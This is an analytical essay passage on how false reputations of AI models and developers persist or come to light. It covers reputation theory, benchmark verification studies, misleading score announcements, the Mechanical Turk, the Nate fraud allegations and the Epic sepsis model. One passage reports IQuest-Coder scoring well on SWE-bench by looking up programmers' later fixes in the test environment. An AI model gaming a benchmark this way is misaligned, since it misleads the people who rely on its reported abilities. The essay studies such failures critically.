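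The proof is by contradiction. Suppose customers never stop thinking that the firm may be committed. They eventually see so many results that they could tell the two kinds of firm apart if the firms behaved differently. Customers must therefore expect an ordinary firm to behave just like a committed one, and they buy the customised product. But the firm can now make low effort with almost no damage to its reputation, because one bad result hardly changes an opinion based on thousands of earlier ones, so it will do this repeatedly. Each lapse is almost impossible to notice, but together they change how often bad results occur, and customers learn what kind of firm it is.

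This argument depends on luck obscuring the firm's effort. If customers could see that effort directly, a single lapse would reveal the truth, and the fear of being caught could keep an ordinary firm honest forever. Customers would then get the service they expected, even though they were wrong about the firm's character. An AI company could have a similarly harmless false reputation if it would skip its safety tests given the chance but never gets one.

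The original theorem assumes that each customer buys once and that the firm can work out what customers believe. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) extends the result to a customer who stays for years and whose opinion the firm can't see. A hospital that keeps private records of a system's mistakes would be roughly this kind of customer.

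The theorem is good evidence against premise 2, but it does not imply that the truth will come out soon. A patient firm may profit from its reputation for a long time first. The second assumption may also fail for AI. If customers get the same results whether or not a developer has tested its model for some rare danger, they can't tell from those results whether it did the tests.

A defender of premise 2 could object that the theorem doesn't test it, because the customers do gradually discover the truth. But if every loss of confidence caused by bad results counts as a discovery, premise 2 has very little content, and the whole argument depends on premise 4, that an unverified falsehood stays undiscovered. The objection also doesn't apply to the songs, which regained their places without anyone learning that the counts were false.

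### How a reputation can persist

Mailath and Samuelson trace the theorem to the fact that someone who reasons correctly and receives unlimited informative evidence "will eventually learn a fixed parameter". Later work has found exceptions by changing each part of that statement.

Customers may see too little of a firm's record to detect a false reputation. In a model by Liu, they see only what the firm did in the previous round. After a round of low effort, the firm sometimes puts in high effort to restore its reputation. The next customer sees this and buys the customised product, and the firm then exploits her. The cycle can continue forever because no customer sees the earlier rounds. A buyer who looks only at a company's latest release can be exploited in a similar way.

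Ratings can also hide a firm's record from customers. Ekmekci studied a market in which an agency sees all of a firm's results but customers see only the agency's latest rating. The firm's reputation can last permanently because customers never learn enough to identify what kind of firm it is. In this case the reputation is mostly deserved, because the firm makes high effort except when the agency is punishing it with a low rating.

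Short memories can even improve a firm's behaviour. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) considers customers who see only a summary of a firm's recent actions. A patient firm can still earn high returns from its reputation. In the class of games the paper studies, the firm behaves well in almost every round of every equilibrium if and only if the customers' memory is shorter than a certain limit. A lasting reputation is therefore not necessarily false.

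In other models, customers have plenty of evidence but misinterpret it. Jehiel and Samuelson assume that customers expect an ordinary firm to exert high effort with some fixed frequency, but the firm watches its record and exerts high effort just often enough to keep them buying. Customers never work this out because they don't consider that the firm's effort might depend on its record.

Finally, the firm itself may change. If customers know that new owners sometimes take over a firm without telling anyone, they can never be completely sure what kind of firm they face, and even a firm with an old reputation for bad service might have improved. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson showed that reputations can then keep their value permanently, as long as changes are rare and the firm is patient enough. AI developers replace their models every few months, so customers can learn only part of what they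 need to know about the next model from evidence about the last one. Customers who were disappointed by one model may believe that the company has fixed the problem in the next.

An undeservedly bad reputation can also last. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which a customer must buy from the firm to see how much effort it makes. If nobody buys, a good firm may never get the chance to prove itself. A reputation that is too high is not protected in this way, because it attracts customers who will test it.

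### How many failures does it take?

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers can show how quickly ordinary use might correct a false reputation. Suppose a system has a reputation for succeeding at 90 per cent of tasks but actually succeeds at 70 per cent. Its users consider only these two possibilities, start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the reputation being true, and can tell whether each task succeeded.

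A success is slightly more likely if the reputation is true, so each one multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. A failure is three times as likely if the reputation is false, so each one divides the odds by 3. To add up evidence of both kinds, statisticians take natural logarithms and measure the result in units called nats. The average evidence against the reputation from one task is

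0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154 nats.

This average is the relative entropy between the two possibilities, which Mailath and Samuelson use to bound how often customers' expectations can be badly wrong. The odds must change by a factor of 81 for the users to reach 9 to 1 against the reputation. Since ln 81 is about 4.39, this takes about 29 tasks (4.39 / 0.154).

Some companies can get through 29 tasks in a morning. But about one group of users in eleven will see five or fewer failures in 29 tasks, and will become more confident in the false reputation than they were at the start. Smaller exaggerations take much longer to detect. If the system really succeeds at 85 per cent of tasks, the same calculation gives about 360 tasks.

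The result depends heavily on whether users recognise failures. Suppose they notice only half of the failures but believe that they notice all of them. The 70 per cent system will then seem to fail at 15 per cent of tasks, which is closer to the 10 per cent they would expect from a system that succeeds at 90 per cent than to the 30 per cent they would expect from one that succeeds at 70 per cent. On average, each new task therefore makes them more confident in the false reputation. With these numbers, this happens whenever users miss more than about 38 per cent of the failures.

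A false reputation can be stable without anyone suppressing evidence if users don't recognize the failures in front of them. A programmer will probably notice if code doesn't run, but may not notice that it contains a security flaw. A system's false reputation for writing working code could therefore end within days, while its false reputation for writing secure code could last for years.

### Surviving repeated checks

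Some falsehoods come out all at once, for example when a tester repeats a benchmark and gets a very different score. Suppose each check has a probability *s* of exposing a particular falsehood, and the checks are independent of each other. The falsehood survives one check with probability 1 − *s*, and it survives *n* checks with probability

(1 − *s*)^*n*.

Suppose *s* is 0.2, so that each check has a 20 per cent chance of finding the falsehood. The falsehood then has only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten checks, so many weak checks can be as effective as one strong check. But if *s* is 0, the falsehood is certain to survive any number of checks.

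The formula also fails if the checks share a weakness. Ten testers who all use the same faulty answer key will probably all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where the later checks only repeat the first, there is an 80 per cent chance that all ten miss the falsehood. An eleventh tester might help, but only with a different answer key.

Repeated checks also change which false claims remain. Imagine 100 false claims about AI systems. For 50 of them, each check has a 20 per cent chance of finding the problem, while for the other 50 the usual checks can't find it. After ten independent checks of every claim, about 5 of the first 50 would remain, along with all 50 of the others. A buyer who looked only at the remaining claims would see about 55 false claims that had each passed ten checks.

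## How many reported AI scores are checked, and what the checks find

Each of the 100 false claims in the last example received ten independent checks. Real AI scores usually receive far fewer, and some receive none. Under Premise 4, a falsehood stays undiscovered without independent verification. How much that premise matters depends on how many scores go unchecked and what people find when they check.

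### How many scores depend on the developer's word

*Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues (June 2026), draws on a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 language models. It calls a score first-party-only if every report of it comes from the model's developer. These make up 15.1 per cent of scores on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, and 12.5 per cent on general benchmarks. The share on safety benchmarks is 0.8 per cent, but much of the evidence for safety claims does not come from benchmarks.

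In the same database, 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark have scores from only one party. That party is usually an outsider, so this figure does not contradict the earlier ones. For example, the database has results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. The results come only from outsiders for 383 of the models, only from the developer for 6, and from both for 12.

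The 383 models are irrelevant to false reputations because the database contains no claims by their developers to check. Developers reported scores for the other 18, and outsiders had also tested 12 of those. About a third of the developers' claims therefore had no outside result in the database, a much larger share than the 1.5 per cent of all models that have only a developer-reported score. Eighteen models is a small group, and outsiders may have published other results elsewhere. But MMLU-Pro is one of the most popular benchmarks, so the unchecked share may well be higher for obscure ones.

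Many of the benchmarks that AI developers report are not widely used. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025, and found 231 in total. Of these, 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in a single release. Even the most popular benchmark, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

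Anyone can run a public benchmark, so outsiders may still check results on a test that only one developer uses, but they have less reason to if there are no competing scores to compare. Developers created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had created.

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 randomly chosen technical reports that developers published with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 8 included any evaluation by a third party, and the other 32 contained only the developer's own claims. These counts may be off by a few, because language models coded the reports and no human checked their work. Outsiders may also have tested the other 32 models after release.

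In 22 of the reports, the developer copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other documents. Developers reran the competing models under the same conditions as their own in only 8. Copying can make one measurement look like several. If a company overstates its score and five competitors reprint it, the score appears in six documents but comes from only one test. Competitors have a good reason to expose an inflated score, but copying it can't show that it is inflated.

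Outsiders who want to repeat a test also need to know how the developer ran it. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of them on average.

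A buyer who has read only a model's announcement will go on believing a false score in it, even if an outside tester has published an accurate one. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both test models after release, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a LessWrong post, observes that people mostly cite other figures.

### What happens when outsiders repeat a test

Epoch AI, a research institute, compared published scores with its own test results for one model from each of eight developers. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

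| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mistral had not published its own score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Epoch AI therefore checked seven developers' own claims.

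This comparison could have missed a fair amount of exaggeration. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The average difference is more informative. The seven developers' figures were only 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average, so it is very unlikely that all the developers were exaggerating by about five points.

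A larger comparison, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), did find a gap. The research fellow Sam Donahue matched 194 scores reported by developers with independent results for the same models and benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.51 to 6.55. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. The project's account of its methods, SPAR's *How We Built This*, gives an example in which the two scores differ by 0.2 points and calls this typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0.

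The estimate of 5.0 is also rough. Only 15 benchmarks had enough results from both sides, and the project used language models to decide which results were comparable. The project's own audit listed 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which model versions the project selected.

Even if the gap is real, it may come from developers honestly choosing settings that suit their models rather than from exaggeration. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold, or harness, moved GPT-5's score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On GPQA Diamond, different prompts and temperatures gave one model scores between 74 and 80 per cent, a range no wider than chance would produce. This difference between the tests may explain why the scores agreed so well on GPQA Diamond but not across a wider range of tests.

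Sometimes the independent tester's score is the wrong one. Many testers use a model through a company that hosts it, and some of these companies cut answers short or return errors, which the tester may count as wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond through some companies and below 40 per cent through others. Independent testers can also disagree with each other. *Evaluation Cards* includes MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2 of 20.9 per cent from Hugging Face and 61.8 per cent from Arcadia Impact, neither of which developed the model.

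Claude Fable 5 was difficult to test for a different reason. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic screened every prompt for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Some testers used one of these apps, which recorded the switch in a separate log, so they could credit Fable 5 with the weaker model's answers if they didn't search the logs. A low independent score would then have made an accurate claim look false.

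Discrepancies are common where scores can be compared. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had measured the same model in the same way on the same benchmark. In 94 of these groups, the scores differed by more than 5 per cent of the scale. A developer's score that is a few points higher than an outsider's is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

### Checked scores are not a random sample

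Most of the scores that outsiders have checked by rerunning the test are probably within several points of what an honest tester would get, and some of that gap comes from differences in method. This is fairly reassuring about those scores, but the evidence does not show that unchecked scores are equally accurate.

Suppose developers announce 1,000 scores, outsiders check 200 of them, and 10 of those, or 5 per cent, turn out to be badly wrong. The error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if the other 800 are all accurate, to 81 per cent, if they are all badly wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but the checks alone can't rule them out. Narrowing the range requires knowing how the outsiders chose which scores to check.

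Independent testers seem to choose tests that are popular, public and easy to run. GPQA Diamond has fewer than 200 questions, and a computer can mark the answers in seconds. Agentic benchmarks take longer and need more equipment, and their results depend more on the tester's choices. They have the highest share of scores reported only by the developer, so outside checks seem to be rarest where a developer has the most freedom to choose favourable conditions. A developer also has less reason to exaggerate its score on a test that it knows several organisations will repeat within days.

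Some outsiders check scores because they seem too good to be true, which would make the checked scores less accurate than average. But large testing organisations mostly run the same set of benchmarks on every important model, so the unchecked scores are probably still less accurate than the checked ones, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Correct numbers that gave a false impression

In December 2024, OpenAI announced results for its model o3 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every other model solved less than 2 per cent of the problems, while o3 could solve over 25 per cent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power for each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested o3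 after its release the following April and found that it solved about 10 per cent. The higher figure had probably come from a version that used more computing power.

OpenAI's number may well have been accurate for the version it tested. But anyone who expected the released model to solve a quarter of the problems was wrong for four months, and outsiders could not test the model until OpenAI released it. The correction came two days after the release. By then it mattered less to buyers, because newer OpenAI models already performed better than o3 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

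Epoch AI was not completely independent of OpenAI, which had paid for the creation of FrontierMath. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and that many contributors to the benchmark had not known the details. The funding did not stop Epoch AI from publishing a score far below the one OpenAI had announced.

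On the LMArena leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Their votes for Meta's Llama 4 were real, but the version Meta entered in 2025 was not the one it released to the public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, recalls that Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

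Llama 4 Maverick is also in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond table, where its published score passed the check. An accurate score on one test therefore does not guarantee that a developer has presented its other results fairly.

Developers can also mislead people by choosing which results to publish. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a few developers could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they did not like. One of them tested 27 private versions.

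Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and luck in the voting shifts each version's rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. If the developer publishes only that rating, recounting the votes would confirm it, because the votes are genuine. But if new users voted on the same version, its rating would fall by about 20 points on average.

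IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, but its score was misleading because of a mistake in the test. The Decoder reports that the test environment apparently included each software project's complete history, including programmers' later fixes for the problems. The model looked up and copied these fixes. A developer called Xeophon noticed the mistake, but the model had already attracted a lot of attention in the first few days after its release. Anyone who had repeated the test in the same environment would probably have got the same score.

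### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

It can be hard to tell a correction from an exaggeration, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement of September 3, 2026. Forlini compared archived copies and found that OpenAI had changed several figures within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and then back to 4.2. The reported score of Anthropic's competing model, Claude Fable 5.1, on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83.

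Some of the changes made Astra look better by comparison, but others, such as higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark, did not. OpenAI said that it had made the changes to give its best estimates, and that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the test run. An engineer at another company told Forlini that such changes are normal in the last hours before a release.

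Astra's score on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6 per cent in a draft OpenAI had sent to journalists to 99.99 per cent in the published version. This was perhaps the most suspicious change, but the new score was very close to the 99.9 per cent that ARC Prize had independently measured with OpenAI's harness.

The hallucination rate is much harder to check. OpenAI measured it with an internal benchmark, and two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not even give the number of test items. Outsiders could see that the figure had changed from 4.2 to 2 and back, but they could not tell which was right. Premise 4 is quite plausible for this claim, because if both figures were wrong, a customer would have had little chance of discovering it from the published evidence.

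### Why a repeated score does not prove an ability

In most of these cases, someone could have repeated the test and confirmed the number without correcting the false impression. Independent verification requires a check that could have shown the claim to be false, so the exact claim matters. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* distinguishes between a criterion, which people can measure directly, and a construct, which is more abstract. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, and it is good evidence that a model can replace a calculator but poor evidence of intelligence, which is a construct.

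Repeating a test checks the reported score. If a developer says that its model answers 86 per cent of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, an outsider can confirm this in an afternoon. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model is as good as a professional scientist, because scientists spend little of their time answering multiple-choice questions. Readers may draw that conclusion even if the developer never claims it.

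Leaked test questions can make an accurate score a misleading measure of a model's ability. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, and 100 of them were in the model's training text with their solutions. The model gets those 100 right from memory and solves 60 per cent of the other 400, so it scores 340 out of 500, or 68 per cent. Outsiders who repeat the test will also get about 68 per cent, and they will overestimate how well the model would do on new problems. An outsider who tested the model on new problems of the same difficulty would find that it solves about 60 per cent.

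Mistakes in the answer key also persist when a test is rerun. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark that accepted "$5" as a correct answer but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In another example, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second place after researchers corrected the faulty questions. Rerunning the original version would only have confirmed the model's undeservedly bad reputation on that test.

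Errors in a benchmark's official answers can also inflate a score. Baack and colleagues cite a July 2025 review which estimated that 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had official answers that contradicted published research. If those official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 71 per cent on these questions, and a model that scored 90 per cent would have to give many of the same wrong answers. More than 60 per cent of the announcements that mentioned this benchmark came out after the review was published.

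Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators designed it to measure programming ability, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Some developers put it under "reasoning", and xAI once put it under "cost-efficient intelligence". An outsider can confirm the score by repeating the test, but that does not show that the test measures reasoning.

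Averages create a similar problem when developers claim that a model is state of the art, or better than all others. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, points out that such a claim suggests a meaningful advantage on most tasks, while the evidence is often only a slightly higher average. Suppose model A scores 70 per cent on each of five tests, and model B scores 69 per cent on four of them and 79 per cent on the fifth. Model B has the higher average, 71 per cent, but does worse on four of the five tests.

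A developer's choice of benchmarks can have a larger effect. The website Live in the Future gives a second-hand account of tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. The model looked competitive with the best models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, but not on the centre's full set of tests, and it was 33 points behind on one test of abstract reasoning. DeepSeek's scores could all have been correct, so an outsider who repeated only the tests in its report could have confirmed every number and still overrated the model.

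A review of 445 benchmark papers, led by researchers at Oxford, found weaknesses in nearly all of them. According to The Decoder, the problems lay in how the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, selected tasks and analysed results. These weaknesses mean that even a confirmed score may be weak evidence for the ability in the benchmark's name, though most of them probably do not make a benchmark useless.

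### Benchmark scores and real work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to a human colleague. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on the real tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

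One research institute's tasks are a narrow sample of human work, and a different employer might have ranked the models differently. The results also don't make the index wrong, because it combines benchmark scores and is not presented as a measure of whether a model could replace an employee. But a manager who used the index to choose between the two leading models would have wrongly thought they were equally good for work like Epoch AI's, and repeating the benchmarks would not have corrected that mistake.

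Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People often design benchmarks to measure progress over earlier models, not to compare models with human workers. Benchmarks also tend to include tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for particular tests. Real work involves finding relevant background information and deciding what matters, which is harder to mark automatically. Epoch AI's staff had to grade the results by hand, which takes much more work than rerunning a multiple-choice test.

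## How falsehoods come to light, and what happens to the reputation afterwards

A programmer noticed that IQuest-Coder could look up its answers, but for a few days most people who admired its score did not know this. According to Premise 2, a false status is stable while the falsehood stays undiscovered, so it matters a great deal who has to discover it.

### Who knows

There are four possibilities when a developer's claim is false:

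- **Nobody knows.** The company reports a score in good faith, but the answer key is wrong.
- **Only insiders know.** The managers have seen their model solve 60 per cent of the problems, and they announce 80 per cent.
- **Some outsiders know.** A tester has published the lower figure, but most buyers haven't read it.
- **Everyone who relies on the claim knows.**

The first three cases look the same to a buyer who hasn't heard the truth, but they differ in how she might learn it. If nobody at the company knows the truth, no employee can leak it, but the company also has no reason to obstruct an outside tester and may even help. Managers who know the truth have a strong reason to obstruct the tester, though any of them could leak it.

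The sociologist Erving Goffman drew a related distinction in his 1963 book *Stigma*, about people whom others look down on for their bodies, histories or beliefs. A discredited person has a difference that others already know about or can see, and has to cope with their reactions. A discreditable person has one that others don't yet know about, such as a criminal record, and has to control that information by deciding whom to tell and whom to avoid. Someone can be both at once, for example if his family knows he was in prison but his employer doesn't.

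Goffman's subjects had usually done nothing wrong by hiding their secrets, but the distinction also applies to false claims. A company that makes false claims is discreditable whether or not its managers know the claims are false. Managers who know make controlling information part of the company's daily work, while those who have made an honest mistake take no precautions.

### The Mechanical Turk

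In 1770, Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a chess-playing machine built to impress the Empress Maria Theresa. A chess master hid in its cabinet and used levers and magnets to play through a figure in Turkish dress, which appeared to run on clockwork. The Turk won most of its games, including one against Napoleon, and its owners exhibited it for 84 years, until a fire destroyed it in 1854. Three years later, its last owner's son published the first full explanation of how it worked.

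The Turk's secret lasted 87 years in one sense, but many people suspected a hoax long before that. Joseph von Racknitz, a courtier in Dresden, published a pamphlet with drawings of how the trick might work. A Baltimore newspaper reported that two youths had seen the chess master William Schlumberger climbing out of the machine. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a real chess machine would never lose, so the Turk, which sometimes did, must contain a person. He was right about the person, but his reasoning was poor, since real chess programs have lost many games, and he got much of the mechanism wrong.

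People could not expose the Turk by playing against it, because it did play good chess. The falsehood was only about how it did so. Exhibitors opened the cabinet's doors before a game to show the machinery inside, but they chose which doors to open and when, and the hidden player moved out of the way.

The suspicions also did little damage to business, because spectators who paid to see a marvel were entertained whether or not they believed in it. The truth would have mattered much more to someone who bought the machine to study its clockwork.

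### Nate

According to US authorities, the shopping app Nate worked the same way. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued him. These allegations are unproven, and the law presumes Saniger innocent of the criminal charges unless prosecutors prove them.

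Nate promised that customers could buy something from any online shop with one tap, because its AI would choose the size and fill in the address and payment details. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), when a prospective investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved, Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time, and more than 99 per cent for the company's target customers and main sites. The SEC alleges that workers, mostly contractors in the Philippines, were completing nearly every order by hand.

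In June 2021, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million that month, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. The company later automated a significant share of its orders, but the SEC says it used bots, simpler programs that work only on websites they have been trained on.

The investor who asked about human involvement had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. This outside check could hardly have exposed the alleged falsehood, because the goods arrive whether software or a person types in the address. An unusually slow order might have looked suspicious, since Saniger had told another investor that orders took 10 seconds on average. According to the complaint, engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases succeeded, and they had a "VIP" list of potential investors'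 email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly.

A storm in the Philippines in October 2021 disrupted the arrangement. According to the indictment, as reported by CBS News in *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded*, Nate opened a second call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog, and Saniger had workers put investors' orders first.

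*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Saniger also controlled information inside the company, by restricting access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and telling employees that the figure was a trade secret. The falsehood would come out only when somebody knew both what he was telling investors and how orders were really placed. Hundreds of contractors must have known that they were placing orders by hand, but they may not have known what he was telling investors, and the investors had never seen the call centre.

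In June 2022, the news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and investors lost tens of millions of dollars. The alleged deception had lasted about three years, and the authorities took almost three more to bring charges.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A false reputation can last just as long without fraud. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, so that hospitals can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test in which the model did much worse than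 in Epic's own figures.

Researchers often measure such models by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores would get about 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model found AUCs from 0.47, which is no better than chance, to 0.83, which is quite good.

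Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons why Epic's results differed from those of outsiders. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so some of the model's apparent success could have come from what the doctor knew. Epic had also compared the predictions with labels not based on clinical criteria, and the model's performance varied between hospitals. These are ordinary mistakes in building a model, and although the outside tests showed that it performed poorly, they did not show that anyone at Epic had lied.

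A weak model's failures are hard to notice in daily use, which helps explain how hundreds of hospitals could use one for three years before a study exposed it. A nurse who responds to a false alarm learns about only one patient, and she expects some false alarms. To find out how many cases the model misses, someone has to go through the records of thousands of patients, including those who never triggered an alert. Hospitals have these records, but they commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues point out.

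Epic released a second version in 2022, and the company's own tests at three sites gave AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong and colleagues then tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and got AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, so this time the results supported the developer's figures. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The test slightly favoured both versions because the researchers, on Epic's advice, left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site. All four health systems had also adjusted the new version to their own patients beforehand, and a hospital that doesn't do this may get worse results.

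Even a confirmed AUC can give a false impression of how useful the alerts are. At the University of Michigan, a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients. About 25 of those flagged would develop sepsis, and the model would miss another 16 cases.

### Who exposes false claims

The three falsehoods came out through an owner's family, a news site and a group of hospital researchers. This variety seems typical. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, the media and industry regulators played important parts in detection, which did not depend on the obvious candidates (investors, auditors and the SEC). People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

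A secret is harder to keep when many people share it. Suppose 100 employees know that a claim is false, and each has a 1 per cent chance of talking in any given year, independently of the others. By the same formula as for repeated checks, the secret has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 5 per cent chance of surviving three. Real employees don't act independently, since they work under the same contracts and see what happens to colleagues who speak up, so a secret could last much longer. If the claim is an honest error like Epic's, there may be no whistleblower, because somebody has to find the error before anyone can report it.

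### The falsehoods that nobody has found

The Turk, Nate and the Epic model are poor evidence about false reputations in general because all three were found out. A history written in 1800 could not have included the full story of the Turk. Ten exposed falsehoods might be 10 out of 20 or 10 out of 1,000, and those ten cases would look the same either way. As with repeated checks, the falsehoods that are still hidden are probably harder to find than the exposed ones.

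To estimate how many falsehoods go undetected, researchers need a group of claims that suddenly received much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to whether they were true. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the companies audited by Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron. When the scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely, and journalists and investors were looking for similar frauds.

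The researchers counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. The rate at which frauds come to light in a group is the rate of fraud multiplied by the chance of detection. The calculation then needs two assumptions:

1. Fraud was equally common in both groups before the scandal.
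2. The extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients.

If both are true, dividing the rate for the other companies by the rate for the former Andersen clients cancels out the rate of fraud and leaves the normal chance of detection:

chance of detection = (rate exposed at other companies) / (rate exposed at former Andersen clients).

Suppose investigators expose fraud at 9 of every 100 former Andersen clients and 3 of every 100 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, 9 of every 100 other companies were also committing it, so normal scrutiny caught a third of the fraudulent ones.

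The actual estimate of the detection rate was also about a third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. It combines frauds that auditors detected with corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical errors. Broader measures gave higher rates, of 47 and 52 per cent. From the best estimate, Dyck and colleagues calculated that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* notes that earlier research had put the figure between 10 and 18 per cent.

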